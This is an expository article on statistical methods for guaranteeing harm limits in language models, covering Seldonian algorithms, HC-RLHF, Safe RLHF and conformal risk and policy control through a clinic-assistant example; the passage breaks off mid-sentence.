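# User-specified harm limits for language models trained with human feedback

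## The original guarantee and the small problems it was built for

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers usually then train it on people's judgements of its answers to make it more helpful and less harmful, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF aims to reduce harmful output, but its users can't choose a limit in advance and count on the model staying within it. Other machine learning research offers that guarantee for much smaller systems. The user defines an unwanted behaviour, sets a limit on it, and gets back either a model that keeps within the limit, with a stated confidence, or no model at all. Whether anyone can offer the same guarantee for language models depends on its exact terms, which are easy to misread.

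Suppose a clinic wants a chat assistant for patients, who will ask about opening hours, doses, chest pain and whether they can stop taking a medicine. The clinic's owner will accept at most 1 harmful answer in 1,000. This is her harm limit, α. Because tests can mislead, she also accepts up to a 5% chance that the certificate she receives is wrong. This is the failure probability, δ, and it applies to the procedure that trains and tests the assistant, not to the assistant's individual answers.

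### Training with human feedback

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual three-stage recipe before adding a safety test (HC-RLHF). The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict good answers that people or larger models wrote for a set of prompts.

Next comes the reward model. Annotators look at two answers to the same prompt x and mark the one they prefer, y⁺, over the other, y⁻. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns such choices into scores. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of y⁺ winning depends on the gap between the two scores:

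P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = exp(r(x, y⁺)) / (exp(r(x, y⁺)) + exp(r(x, y⁻))) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have the same score, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring answer is preferred about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the gap between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. A score of zero therefore does not mean "neutral" or "harmless", which makes it harder to interpret a score as an amount of harm.

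In the last stage the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. Chasing the score alone makes the answers worse, so the objective carries a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The model in training is π, and π_ref is usually the model that came out of supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π's probabilities for different answers have moved from those of π_ref, and the weight β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement.

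Nothing in this objective represents a limit of 1 harmful answer in 1,000. Developers commonly train one reward model for both helpfulness and harmlessness, or combine the scores of two, and the clinic's owner could ask them to give harmlessness more weight. But she would not know how many harmful answers the model would still give at that weight until after it was trained.

### A promise about the algorithm

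Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) made much the same complaint about machine learning in general in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. Designers of learning algorithms normally write down an objective f and have the algorithm search for the solution θ (a set of model weights, say) that maximises it. A user who wants to prevent some behaviour can forbid certain θ, but then she has to know which ones cause it, and nobody can tell from a neural network's weights whether the robot it controls will hurt someone. Or she can subtract a penalty from f, but then she has to decide how heavily to weight it. Either way, the user has to do the work of preventing harm, and she may be a medical expert who knows little about statistics. The paper aimed to move that work to the algorithm's designer.

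An algorithm is *Seldonian*, after Hari Seldon in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

D is the whole training set, a is the algorithm, and a(D) is the model it produces from D. The harm measure g scores that model's behaviour, and a score of zero or less is acceptable. For the clinic, g would be the share of harmful answers minus 0.001. The harm limit is therefore part of g, while δ is set separately and limits how often the algorithm may return a model that breaks the harm limit. The paper's supplement gives an example of the same form, a tumour classifier whose user wants the probability of a false negative to be at most 0.1%.

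The data set D is the only random quantity in the formula. A finished model either stays within the limit or doesn't, so the probability that a particular θ is safe is either 0 or 1, though we don't know which. Different clinics may collect different data and so end up with different models. The formula therefore constrains the algorithm. If a hundred clinics drew their own data sets from the same source and ran the same procedure, we would expect at most about five to receive an assistant that exceeds 1 harmful answer in 1,000. This does not mean that 5% of an assistant's answers are harmful, or that 5% of patients are at risk.

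δ is a share of all runs, including those that end with no model, rather than a share of the certificates issued. Suppose the clinic's training is so poor that every candidate exceeds the limit. A valid test may still pass 5 in 100 of them, and every certificate it issues will then be wrong, even though the guarantee holds. "At most a 5% chance that the certificate is wrong" therefore describes the procedure before it starts, when nobody knows whether there will be a certificate.

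Thomas and colleagues considered and rejected a version of an algorithm that keeps every model the data show to be safe with 95% confidence and picks the best of those. Each check errs at most 5% of the time, but a search over many models will turn up some that looked safe by luck. In the worst case the errors add up, so if each check has an error rate of δ, the chance of returning a bad model from k candidates can reach kδ. At 5% per check, the bound reaches 100% with 20 models and no longer guarantees anything.

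### Split, select, test

The regression and classification algorithms in the 2019 paper avoid this problem by splitting the data in two. The regression version uses 20% of the data to choose a model and 80% to test it, whereas machine learning normally uses the larger share for training.

The algorithm selects a single candidate model using the smaller portion of the data. It searches for a model that does well on the main objective and seems likely to pass the later test, and it can take the test's form and sample size into account. A model chosen because it does well on one data set tends to do worse on the next, so the algorithm uses a wider safety margin at this stage than in the test itself. In the t-test variant, the margin is twice as wide. This factor of two is a rule of thumb, and the supplement leaves open whether it is enough.

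The safety test then measures g on data that played no part in choosing the candidate. With m measurements, an average of ḡ and a standard deviation of s, Student's t-test gives an upper bound on the true value:

U = ḡ + (s / √m) · t

The factor t comes from a standard table and is about 1.65 for δ = 0.05 and a large sample. If U is zero or less, the user gets the candidate. Otherwise she gets the message *No Solution Found* (NSF). The limit on bad releases holds even if the candidate comes from a careless search or a bad batch of training data, because only one model is tested, once, on fresh data. All of this happens before release, whereas conformal policy control, a later method, enforces a limit while the model answers.

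Returning "No Solution Found" (NSF) counts as acceptable by definition. This makes sense when there is a fallback, such as the treatment a doctor has already prescribed, but much less sense when a new decision is needed. An algorithm that always returned NSF would meet the Seldonian definition but be useless. An algorithm may return NSF because it had too little data or because no model could ever meet the requirement, and the user cannot tell which from the message.

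The t-test is exact only if the average ḡ follows a normal distribution. The usual reason to expect this is the central limit theorem, which describes what happens as the sample size goes to infinity. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm *quasi-Seldonian* if it relies on reasonable but false assumptions of this sort. Hoeffding's inequality avoids them. It replaces the second term of U with b · √(ln(1/δ) / 2m), where b is the range of values a measurement can take, and it holds for any distribution within that range. However, it needs more data. In an invented hiring problem with δ = 0.05, the Hoeffding version needed around 300,000 past applicants before it returned a solution more than half the time. The t-test version needed around 10,000, and its failure rate still stayed under 5%.

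The shortcut would be dangerous for the clinic, though. If a test of 500 answers turns up no harmful ones, the average harm and the standard deviation are both 0, so the t-test puts the upper bound on the harm rate at exactly zero and the assistant passes. But an assistant that gives 2 harmful answers in 1,000, twice the limit, has about a 37% chance of passing this way, far above the 5% stated in the certificate. The supplement warns in general terms that a quasi-Seldonian algorithm may hide an assumption too wrong to be responsible, and asks designers to state their assumptions openly.

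### Grades and fairness

The first experiment on real data used the records of 43,303 students from Brazil. The task was to predict a student's grade point average over the first three semesters at university, on a scale up to 4, from nine entrance exam scores. The unwanted behaviour was a gap between men and women in the average prediction error. A model could predict higher grades for one sex if that sex earned them, but it could not overestimate men's grades and underestimate women's. Ordinary linear regression, a small neural network and a random forest all did this, with gaps of 0.27 or 0.28 grade points, although they used only the exam scores. The researchers then limited the gap to 0.05, with δ = 0.05. Three variants of their t-test algorithm produced gaps of 0.03, 0.03 and 0.01. They never returned NSF, and their predictions were slightly less accurate overall.

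This experiment is weaker evidence for the 95% figure than it looks. The researchers trained 43,303 times, each time leaving out one student and using all the others. The training sets were therefore almost identical, unlike the fresh draws of D in the formula. The experiment is more useful for showing how specifying an outcome differs from tuning a weight.

The researchers also ran a linear regression with an ordinary penalty on the gap. With a penalty weight λ of 0.1 the gap was 0.26, and with a weight of 1.0 it was 0.04. A penalty can therefore keep the gap under the limit of 0.05, but a user can't tell beforehand that a weight of 1.0 will do this and 0.1 won't. The effect of λ depends on the size of the prediction error it is balanced against, which she doesn't know. The limit itself is in grade points, so she can choose it by deciding how large a gap she would accept. A method is *predictable*,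 in the sense that matters for the clinic, when the user gets the outcome she specifies. With a penalty, she can only set a weight and then check the result. The β of RLHF is a weight of this kind, as is any factor that balances a helpfulness score against a harmlessness score.

Predictability requires a way for the user to specify what she wants. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a plain-language account of the work, describes the interface for classifiers. The user types a formula, such as one requiring that the false negative rates for men and women differ by at most 0.1, and the algorithm parses and enforces it. The second experiment, which now predicted whether a student's average would reach 3.0, applied five published definitions of fairness through this interface. Demographic parity requires similar shares of positive predictions among men and women, with a tolerance of 0.15. Equal opportunity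 requires similar false negative rates, with a tolerance of 0.2. The other three were disparate impact, equalized odds and predictive equality.

This experiment comes much closer to testing the guarantee itself. For each training set size, the researchers ran 250 trials, each with a newly drawn training set, and tested the resulting classifier on students outside that set. The training sets all came from one pool of students, but they really did differ from one another. Both the strict and the quasi-Seldonian classifiers stayed below the 5% failure rate under all five definitions. Two existing methods for fair classification, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each violated at least one. The comparison is slightly unfair, since neither method was designed to enforce all five, but with small training sets they also violated definitions they were designed for. However, the Seldonian algorithms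 often returned no classifier when they had little data, and in some cases their classifiers were less accurate.

### Insulin

The third experiment is the closest to clinical use. A person with type 1 diabetes injects insulin before a meal, and a bolus calculator works out the dose from their current blood sugar, the carbohydrates in the meal and two personal settings. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar, which can lead to confusion, coma and death. Thomas and colleagues simulated one adult in a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials, and used a reinforcement learning algorithm to search for better settings based on records of past days.

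The user only had to recognise a bad day when she saw one, and did not need to know which settings produce bad days. With a probability of at least 95%, the algorithm must not switch to settings that make low blood sugar more prevalent than under the doctor's initial choice. The limit was therefore the prevalence of low blood sugar under the current treatment, not a fixed number such as 1 in 1,000.

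The procedure also differed from the one for grades. The researchers chose 27 ranges of settings beforehand and tested them all on the same data, without splitting it. To keep the total chance of error within 5%, they divided δ among the tests, which is practical for 27 candidates but not for a continuous space of them.

Over 200 trials, the algorithm never chose settings that increased low blood sugar. If the true failure rate were 1.5%, the chance of seeing no failures in 200 trials would be about 5%, so the real rate was probably well below the limit. The algorithm sometimes proposed a change with one month of data and always did with five. Without the constraint, the same algorithm often made low blood sugar worse until it had about 75 days of data, even though its objective also penalised low blood sugar. In further runs with all ten of the simulator's adults, at 32 trials each, the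 failure rate also stayed well below 5%.

But the new settings increased the time the patient spent with *high* blood sugar, which no constraint prohibited. When the researchers moved the constraint to high blood sugar, the algorithm returned NSF in every trial. They checked and found that this was correct, because each of the 27 options would have either broken the constraint or done worse on the main objective.

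### What the authors did not claim

The blood sugar result is a mild case of undesirable behaviour that the user never considered, which Thomas and colleagues excluded from their guarantee from the start. Their framework addresses a narrower problem, in which users know what they don't want but have no effective way to specify it. It does not give machines morality or human values. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017), an early version of the paper, made the same reservations and added that in general nobody can guarantee that undesirable behaviour will never occur. According to UMass Amherst, an algorithm required to be certain would be unable to act at all. The researchers also offered the experiments only as proof of principle, and said that neither insulin algorithm was meant for direct clinical use.

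A bolus calculator with two settings can go wrong in two main ways, and the constraint still did not catch one of them. A clinic's assistant can give a wrong dose, miss the signs of a stroke, reveal another patient's details or talk someone out of seeing a doctor. The owner, or whoever judges the answers for her, has to recognise all of these as harm, as well as harms that nobody has listed.

The guarantee also covers only a single run. If the owner repeats the procedure k times, the chance of at least one bad release can reach kδ, so an assistant that she retrains every month at δ = 5% could carry a risk of up to 60% over a year. The guarantee also assumes that the people who use the model resemble the people in the data, and the 2019 supplement leaves open whether it still holds when the two groups differ slightly. UMass Amherst's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*, the software that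 grew out of the framework, lists later extensions to environments that keep changing, to a classifier that moves to a city with different demographics, and to training data that an attacker has corrupted. It also lists machine-checked proofs of the guarantees. The toolkit's own examples still involve grades, criminal records and insulin.

The 2019 problems were small, which helped. The grade models were linear, with a weight for each exam score, and the insulin algorithm chose among 27 options. The smallest language model that Chittepu and colleagues trained with HC-RLHF has about 1.5 billion weights. The number of weights doesn't affect the safety test, which measures only behaviour, but it does affect candidate selection, because the search has to find a model that will pass the test. The supplement already lists the amount of computing the search needs as a concern for large data sets.

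The outcome was also a recorded or measured number, either a grade or a blood sugar level for every minute of the day. No instrument can measure whether a paragraph about chest pain is harmful. The population was fixed too. The students used to test the classifiers came from the same records as those used to train them, and the insulin algorithm treated one simulated patient at a time, who ate three meals a day. The clinic's patients will type whatever they like, and none of them will have typed anything yet when the owner asks for her certificate.

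## Testing a model after training on human feedback

The safety test measures only a model's behaviour, so a test that is valid for a grade predictor with nine weights should also be valid for a language model with billions. HC-RLHF, which Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues published in June 2025, relies on this. It makes an existing training method, Safe RLHF, more cautious and adds a safety test at the end.

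### Why the number of weights drops out

The safety test's guarantee doesn't get weaker as models grow, because the developer fixes the candidate before anyone uses the test prompts. The uncertainty about the candidate's average harm then depends only on how many answers the test measures and how widely the measurements vary. With 4,000 test prompts and δ = 0.1, the t-test adds about 0.02 standard deviations to the measured average, whether the model has 3 billion weights or 3 trillion. A bound that relies on the training data alone can get weaker as models grow, because it has to allow for a model flexible enough to memorise its training examples, behave well on all of them and behave badly elsewhere.

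Some of this argument's conditions are harder to meet with a language model. The system in use has to be the one that was tested. If the clinic later rewrites the instructions that precede every conversation, or changes how randomly the model picks its words, the new system is untested. The test prompts also have to be new to the model. A grade predictor is trained from scratch, but a language model has already been trained on a large part of the web, which may include the public collections of safety prompts that a tester would use. It may then do better on those prompts than on patients' questions. The clinic could avoid this by writing its own test questions and keeping them private.

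Model size can still affect how often a useful model passes. At δ = 0.1, a candidate whose true average lies exactly on the limit has a 10% chance of passing. With 4,000 prompts, the chance rises to about 90% once the average is 0.04 standard deviations below the limit. With 1,000 prompts, the average has to be 0.08 standard deviations below. Training may more easily bring a larger model that far below the limit while keeping it helpful, or the model may be too expensive to retrain until it gets there. In both cases, the 10% chance of passing at the limit stays the same, and only the share of runs that end in NSF changes.

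### Safe RLHF

Josef Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF in 2023. Annotators in ordinary RLHF often give one overall preference, which is confusing when the more helpful of two answers is also the more harmful. Safe RLHF collects separate judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness. The helpfulness judgements train a reward model, r, and the harmfulness judgements train a cost model, C, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers. The training algorithm then searches for the language model with the highest average reward among those whose average cost is at most a threshold τ, which Dai and colleagues set to zero.

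Ideally, every possible answer to every prompt would have a cost of zero or less, but *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) explains that it is hard to train a neural network under a constraint on every possible answer. Safe RLHF and many of its successors therefore apply the threshold to the average cost, so a model can meet it and still produce a good deal of harm.

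Safe RLHF enforces the constraint by training the language model on the combined score r − λC and adjusting λ throughout training. λ rises while the average of C is above τ, so harmful answers lose more points, and falls while the average is below τ. The algorithm finds the weight λ for whatever threshold τ the user chooses, which removes one of the difficulties with penalties.

Training a model to keep its average cost within a limit τ doesn't guarantee that it will. The algorithm estimates the average cost from answers it samples during training, and nobody tests the finished model on new prompts. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the constraint changes the solution, the exact solution has an average cost equal to τ. A small estimation error can then put the model over the limit.

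### Training with a margin

HC-RLHF keeps the two separate scores and splits the prompts into a part for training and a part for the safety test. In training it replaces Safe RLHF's constraint with a pessimistic one:

C̄ + K(δ) · s ≤ τ

C̄ is the average cost of recent answers and s is their standard deviation. The factor K(δ) sets the width of the margin:

K(δ) = 4 · t_B / √B + 2 · t_n / √n

Here B is the number of answers in a training step, n is the number of prompts in the safety test, and t_B and t_n are the usual factors from Student's t-test for samples of those sizes. The term with n is the doubled margin from the 2019 algorithms. The term with B allows for the small batch used in each training step. Chittepu and colleagues found by experiment, rather than by derivation, that the multipliers 4 and 2 balanced safety and helpfulness well.

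The margin is very wide. The researchers trained on four graphics processors, each handling 32 answers per step. If that makes B 128, and n is 4,000 as in their main experiments, K is about 0.5. Suppose the costs have a standard deviation of 5 and τ is zero. Training then pushes the average cost down to −2.5, while the safety test requires an average of only about −0.1. A candidate that even roughly satisfies its training constraint is therefore almost certain to pass.

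As in Safe RLHF, an adjustable weight λ enforces the constraint. The score for each answer becomes

r̃ − λC − λK · (C² − 2C̄C) / (2s)

where r̃ is the reward after the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The last term comes from the standard deviation in the constraint. Apart from a constant, it equals −λK(C − C̄)² / (2s), so an answer loses points for having a cost far from the average in either direction. This has an odd side effect. With K at 0.5, once an answer's cost is more than two standard deviations below the average, making it still less harmful lowers its score, because it spreads the costs further apart. The effect is probably small in practice, since few answers are that far out, but it follows from limiting a mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation.

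The algorithm generates two answers to each training prompt, compares their scores, and makes the better one more likely. If training goes badly, the safety test still limits the release of bad models.

### The test and its proof

For the test, the candidate answers each of m held-out prompts once and the cost model scores the answers. Each score minus the threshold gives one measurement of g:

ĝᵢ = C(xᵢ, yᵢ) − τ

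From these the t-test computes the upper bound U, which has to be zero or less for the candidate to pass.

Chittepu and colleagues' printed algorithm leaves out the "− τ", so it compares the upper bound on the average cost with zero instead of with the limit τ. This makes no difference at τ = 0, but at τ = −12 the algorithm would release a candidate with an average cost of −5, well above the limit. The proof has the same omission, because it equates the average cost with g, although the researchers define g with τ subtracted. Subtracting τ from each cost corrects both the algorithm and the proof.

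With that correction the proof takes three steps. As before, a(D) is whatever the algorithm returns, and θ is the candidate.

Pr(g(a(D)) > 0)
= Pr(g(θ) > 0 and U ≤ 0)
≤ Pr(g(θ) > U)
≤ δ

The first line is the probability of a bad release. NSF counts as g = 0 by definition, so a bad release requires both an unsafe candidate and a passing test, which gives the second line.

The third line follows because g(θ) is above U whenever g(θ) is above zero and U is not. The event "g(θ) is above U" therefore includes every bad release, so its probability is at least as high as that of a bad release. It also includes some harmless cases, such as a safe candidate that is less safe than the test result indicates.

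The last step of the proof relies on the t-test's upper bound falling below the true value with probability at most δ. This requires measurements that are independent and correct on average. They are independent because the test prompts are drawn separately and were not used in training. They are correct on average if the candidate writes the answers and the prompts come from the population in which it will work. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about the prompts may fail after release. The step holds for every possible candidate, so it also holds when the candidate depends on the training data. The proof does not depend on the model's architecture or number of weights.

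HC-RLHF is quasi-Seldonian because its t-test assumes a normally distributed average, as Chittepu and colleagues state. This assumption is safer here than with the clinic's yes-or-no labels. Cost scores vary from answer to answer, so their standard deviation won't be zero, and the average of 4,000 scores should be close to normal. An answer type that occurs once in 10,000 answers has a 67% chance of being absent from the test. Even if such answers scored 50 points above the rest, they would raise the average by only 0.005. The t-test can therefore measure the average cost well while missing a rare harm.

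HC-RLHF might not need the t-test. An appendix replaces it with Hoeffding's inequality. If the costs lie between −20 and 20 and again have a standard deviation of 5, then 4,000 prompts at δ = 0.1 give a Hoeffding margin of about 0.7, compared with 0.1 for the t-test. This is still far less than the 2.5 by which training already undershoots the limit. However, the inequality needs a known range, and a cost model trained on comparisons has no natural maximum or minimum score. The developer would have to clip the scores at fixed values before the test, and the guarantee would then apply to the clipped scores.

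### What the experiments tested

Chittepu and colleagues trained three small open models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B (B stands for billion weights). They tested the guarantee on the smallest, with τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. In each of 30 trials, they resampled 1,000 training examples from their data, ran HC-RLHF and measured the outcome on a large held-out set. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, and none broke the limit on the held-out set.

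If the trials were independent, zero failures in 30 would put a 95% upper limit of about 9.5% on the failure rate, just under the promised 10%. But all 30 training sets came from one collection, so the trials don't measure how much the results would vary if someone collected the data again.

A more serious problem is that the trials give almost no evidence about the safety test. A failure in this experiment means that the test released an unsafe candidate, and none of the candidates were unsafe. A test that approved every candidate would also have produced 30 releases and no failures. The trials do show that the pessimistic training worked on this model at this threshold. The trials of the 2019 classifiers were harder, because there was often too little data and the algorithms had to return NSF.

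Checking the safety test directly would take little compute, because it requires no training. A researcher could measure one trained model's average cost on a very large set of prompts and set τ slightly below that average, so that the model is just over the limit. The researcher could then run the test several hundred times, each time on 4,000 newly drawn prompts, and count the passes. The model should pass in about 10% of the runs or fewer. A higher rate would mean that the normal approximation was inaccurate or the measurements were not independent.

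In a second experiment, the researchers lowered the threshold τ in steps and ran both methods once at each value. They used the Llama model, with 72,000 training samples and 4,000 for the safety test. Both methods produced models within the limit at 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF did at −9 and −12. Chittepu and colleagues note that one trial per threshold can't establish a failure rate. The result is roughly what one would expect from the training constraints alone, since Safe RLHF targets τ and HC-RLHF targets a value well below it. A Safe RLHF user who needed −12 might have done as well by setting the threshold to −15, but she would have had to guess the margin, with no test of whether it was large enough.

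The researchers also asked a language model to compare the two methods' answers. They call this judge GPT-4, but in the experimental details they list GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model. The overall comparison used prompts from eight risk categories, such as crime, privacy and physical harm. The comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness used 100 unseen prompts.

| Model | Judged on | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
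|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | Overall | 28% | 55% | 17% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Overall | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

HC-RLHF is ahead in every row, which is encouraging because a more cautious method could easily have become less helpful. Its lead in helpfulness is solid, since gaps this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the two methods were equally helpful. For harmlessness, which HC-RLHF is meant to control, the corresponding figures are about 6% for Llama and 10% for Qwen, so chance remains a possible explanation for those gaps.

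None of these comparisons directly shows whether an assistant meets a harm limit, because it can be less harmful than its rival and still exceed the limit. The cost model's scores are the closest thing to a count of harmful answers. Between 97% and 99% of HC-RLHF's answers scored on the safe side of zero, depending on the model and on whether the answer was more or less helpful than Safe RLHF's. Roughly 1% to 3% did not, even though the average cost was within its limit. The clinic's owner accepts harmful answers only 0.1% of the time. The prompts came from a safety dataset rather than from patients, and it is doubtful that a score of zero marks the boundary of harm, but an average cost of zero or less is clearly not the guarantee she wants.

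### Failing and trying again

When a run ends with NSF, the obvious next step is to change something and run it again. Suppose the clinic's developer trains ten assistants in a row, all slightly over the limit, and tests each on fresh prompts at δ = 0.05. Each has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one of them passes can then reach

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

The developer stops at the first pass, and the owner receives a single certificate that gives a failure probability of 5%. A developer can make repeated attempts without being dishonest, for example by testing several versions of the model saved during training or by comparing a few values of β on the test data. HC-RLHF's wide training margin accounts for repeated use of the training data but not for repeated safety tests.

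The simplest remedy is to divide δ among the attempts, as the 2019 insulin algorithm did among its 27 candidates. Ten tests at 0.5% each keep the total within 5%. The factor t rises from 1.65 to 2.58, so each test needs about two and a half times as many prompts for the same margin. A developer who doesn't know how many attempts she will need can allow 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous amount for each one after that, since these never add up to more than 5%. By the tenth attempt, a test needs between five and six times as many prompts as a single test at 5%, and it depends on the normal approximation far out in the tail, where it is least reliable.

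If the developer reads the answers that failed and trains the next assistant to avoid them, the old prompts become training data and can't be used as a test again. New prompts solve that problem, but they don't reduce the 40%, which was already calculated with new prompts for every attempt, so she also needs the divided δ.

The one exception is when the developer learns only that the assistant failed, without seeing the bound or the answers. She can then use the same prompts again, with δ divided between the tests. Her second assistant would have been the same whichever prompts the first one failed on, so the test prompts have not influenced it. Few developers would like working with so little information, but an outside tester could impose this restriction.

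A developer may also want to keep the same assistant and extend the test, for example when the bound came out just above zero after 4,000 prompts. Repeating a t-test after each new batch, and stopping as soon as it passes, gives extra chances to pass in the same way. Sequential tests avoid this. One kind works like a series of bets. Suppose the labels are yes-or-no and the limit is the clinic's 1 in 1,000. The tester starts with a stake of 1. Each harmless answer raises the stake by 0.05%, and each harmful answer halves it. At a true harm rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 these are fair odds, and at any higher rate the tester loses on average. If the true rate is at or above the limit, the stake therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This lets the tester check the stake after every answer and issue the certificate when it reaches 20.

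Certifying an assistant takes about 6,000 prompts if it gives no harmful answers, and each harmful answer adds about 1,400. To test ten assistants, the developer can start each with a stake of 0.1 and still require the stake to reach 20 before certifying it. The chance of wrongly certifying any of the ten then stays within 5%, and she can stop testing a hopeless assistant early without raising that limit.

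### Work since HC-RLHF

No replication of HC-RLHF seems to have appeared by October 2026, nor any run of it on a model with more than 3 billion weights. Later work from the University of Massachusetts group, *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its average. It compares its method with Safe RLHF and plain supervised fine-tuning, but not with HC-RLHF. *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) describes a related method with the same structure as HC-RLHF but a different guarantee. The method combines training on human preferences with a safety test that guards against a model that performs poorly, without needing to know the true reward.

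Some work on candidate selection has used larger models. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) fine-tuned models of 4, 8 and 9 billion weights on new tasks while limiting the damage to their safety training. The user sets the share of safety examples, 5% in the main experiments, on which the safe answer may become noticeably less likely. At each step, the algorithm corrects the direction of training just enough to respect this limit. The correction is reliable only if it is computed from all the safety examples, but in practice the algorithm uses small batches, and the researchers warn that the resulting noise can lead to violations. The algorithm returns the final model without a pass-or-fail test. A developer could still train the clinic's candidate this way and run the safety test afterwards, since the test can be applied to any candidate, however it was trained.

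Other papers describe their results as guarantees, but these results would not give the clinic's owner her certificate. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable weight λ with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the threshold. It shows that the optimal solution of this training problem exceeds the threshold by at most a small amount, but real training may stop short of the optimum. Du and colleagues bound how far the model that their algorithm returns can exceed the threshold, but they assume that annotators choose between answers as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, and their basic result depends on how well the preference data cover the possible prompts and answers. Both results are useful for designing a training method, but neither involves measuring the finished model on new prompts, which is how HC-RLHF detects when training has gone wrong.

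*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) measures a finished model, but only one prompt at a time. The owner could use its method to bound the chance of a harmful answer to one question about chest pain, but she would learn nothing about the questions she had not thought of.

*C-SafeGen* (2026) describes the recent method most similar to the safety test. It measures risk with a guardrail model, a classifier that sorts answers into risk levels. For a given way of generating answers, the method computes a high-confidence upper bound on this measured risk. It also certifies a set of generation settings that keep the risk within a chosen threshold. If the certificate holds for all the settings at once, the owner can pick the most helpful one without further tests. She can also reduce the risk by changing how the model generates answers, without retraining it.

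## Enforcing the limit while the model answers

If the clinic's candidate fails the safety test, the owner gets NSF, even if withholding a few of the candidate's riskier answers would have brought it within the harm limit. Other methods start from a model that may be over the limit and change what reaches the patient, by withholding some answers or making them less likely. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) call this regulation, as opposed to certification. They point out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the model it returns but can't make someone else's unsafe model safe to use. This matters to a clinic that buys its assistant and can't retrain it.

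### Conformal risk control

Much of this work builds on conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024. Suppose the clinic's assistant drafts an answer and a separate program gives the draft a confidence score. The patient sees the draft only if its score reaches a threshold λ, and is otherwise told to phone the clinic. The loss L(λ) is 1 if the patient sees a harmful answer and 0 if not. The original method relies on the loss never increasing as λ rises, which holds here because raising λ can only withhold more drafts.

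To set the threshold, the owner collects n calibration questions, has a judge label the drafted answers, and takes the lowest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 stands for the next patient's answer. Nobody has labelled it yet, so the formula counts it as harmful. If the next question comes from the same population as the calibration questions, it is no more likely to be the bad one than any of the others, and the average over all n + 1 therefore applies to it too. The result is

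E[L for the next patient] ≤ α

With 9,999 calibration questions and a limit of 1 in 1,000, the threshold may let through at most 9 harmful answers. With fewer than 999 questions, the extra 1 alone puts the rate over the limit, and the assistant has to withhold every answer.

### What a limit on the average allows

The expectation E averages over the next patient and also over the calibration questions that the owner happened to collect. There is no δ in the formula. Suppose the limit is 10% and many clinics each calibrate their own assistant. If nine calibrations in ten lead to 5% harm and the tenth leads to 55%, the average is

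0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%

and the guarantee holds, although one clinic in ten has an assistant that does harm more than half the time. A Seldonian guarantee with δ = 5% rules this out, because a tenth of the clinics are over the limit. But it would allow 95 clinics in 100 to have exactly 10% harm and the other 5 to have 100%, for an average of 14.5%, which conformal risk control rules out. As Prinster and colleagues say, neither kind of guarantee is always the stronger one.

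Such lopsided results are unlikely with a large calibration set. A more common problem is that the threshold is set to meet the limit exactly, so the assistant ends up slightly over it nearly as often as under it. If the clinic has 9,999 calibration questions, the unfiltered assistant is well over the limit, and no two scores are tied, then the filtered assistant has about a 46% chance of exceeding 1 harmful answer in 1,000, though only about a 0.5% chance of exceeding 2 in 1,000. The owner wanted at most a 5% chance of being over the limit at all. With the same data, she can cut the chance to about 3% by letting through 4 harmful calibration answers instead of 9. This makes the filter stricter, so more patients are told to phone.

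The formula also averages harm over all questions asked, including those the assistant declined. The owner might prefer to limit harm per answer shown. That quantity can rise as the filter gets stricter, because hiding harmless answers makes the harmful ones a larger share of those shown, so the original proof no longer holds. To repair it, Prinster and colleagues start from the strictest threshold, relax it step by step, and stop at the first failure. They show that the average loss stays within α + Kε, where K is how fast the loss can change with the threshold and ε is how far the chosen threshold moves, on average, when one calibration example is swapped for another.

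### Conformal policy control

A filter can only show or hide the model's answer. Conformal policy control, the main method in the same paper, changes how likely the model is to give each answer. It needs a safe baseline model, π₀, whose harm is already within the limit, and an optimised model, π₁, which may be more helpful but whose harm is unknown. The developer can train π₁ in any way, but the method must be able to compute the probability that each model gives to any answer.

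The method limits how much more often than the baseline the new model may give an answer:

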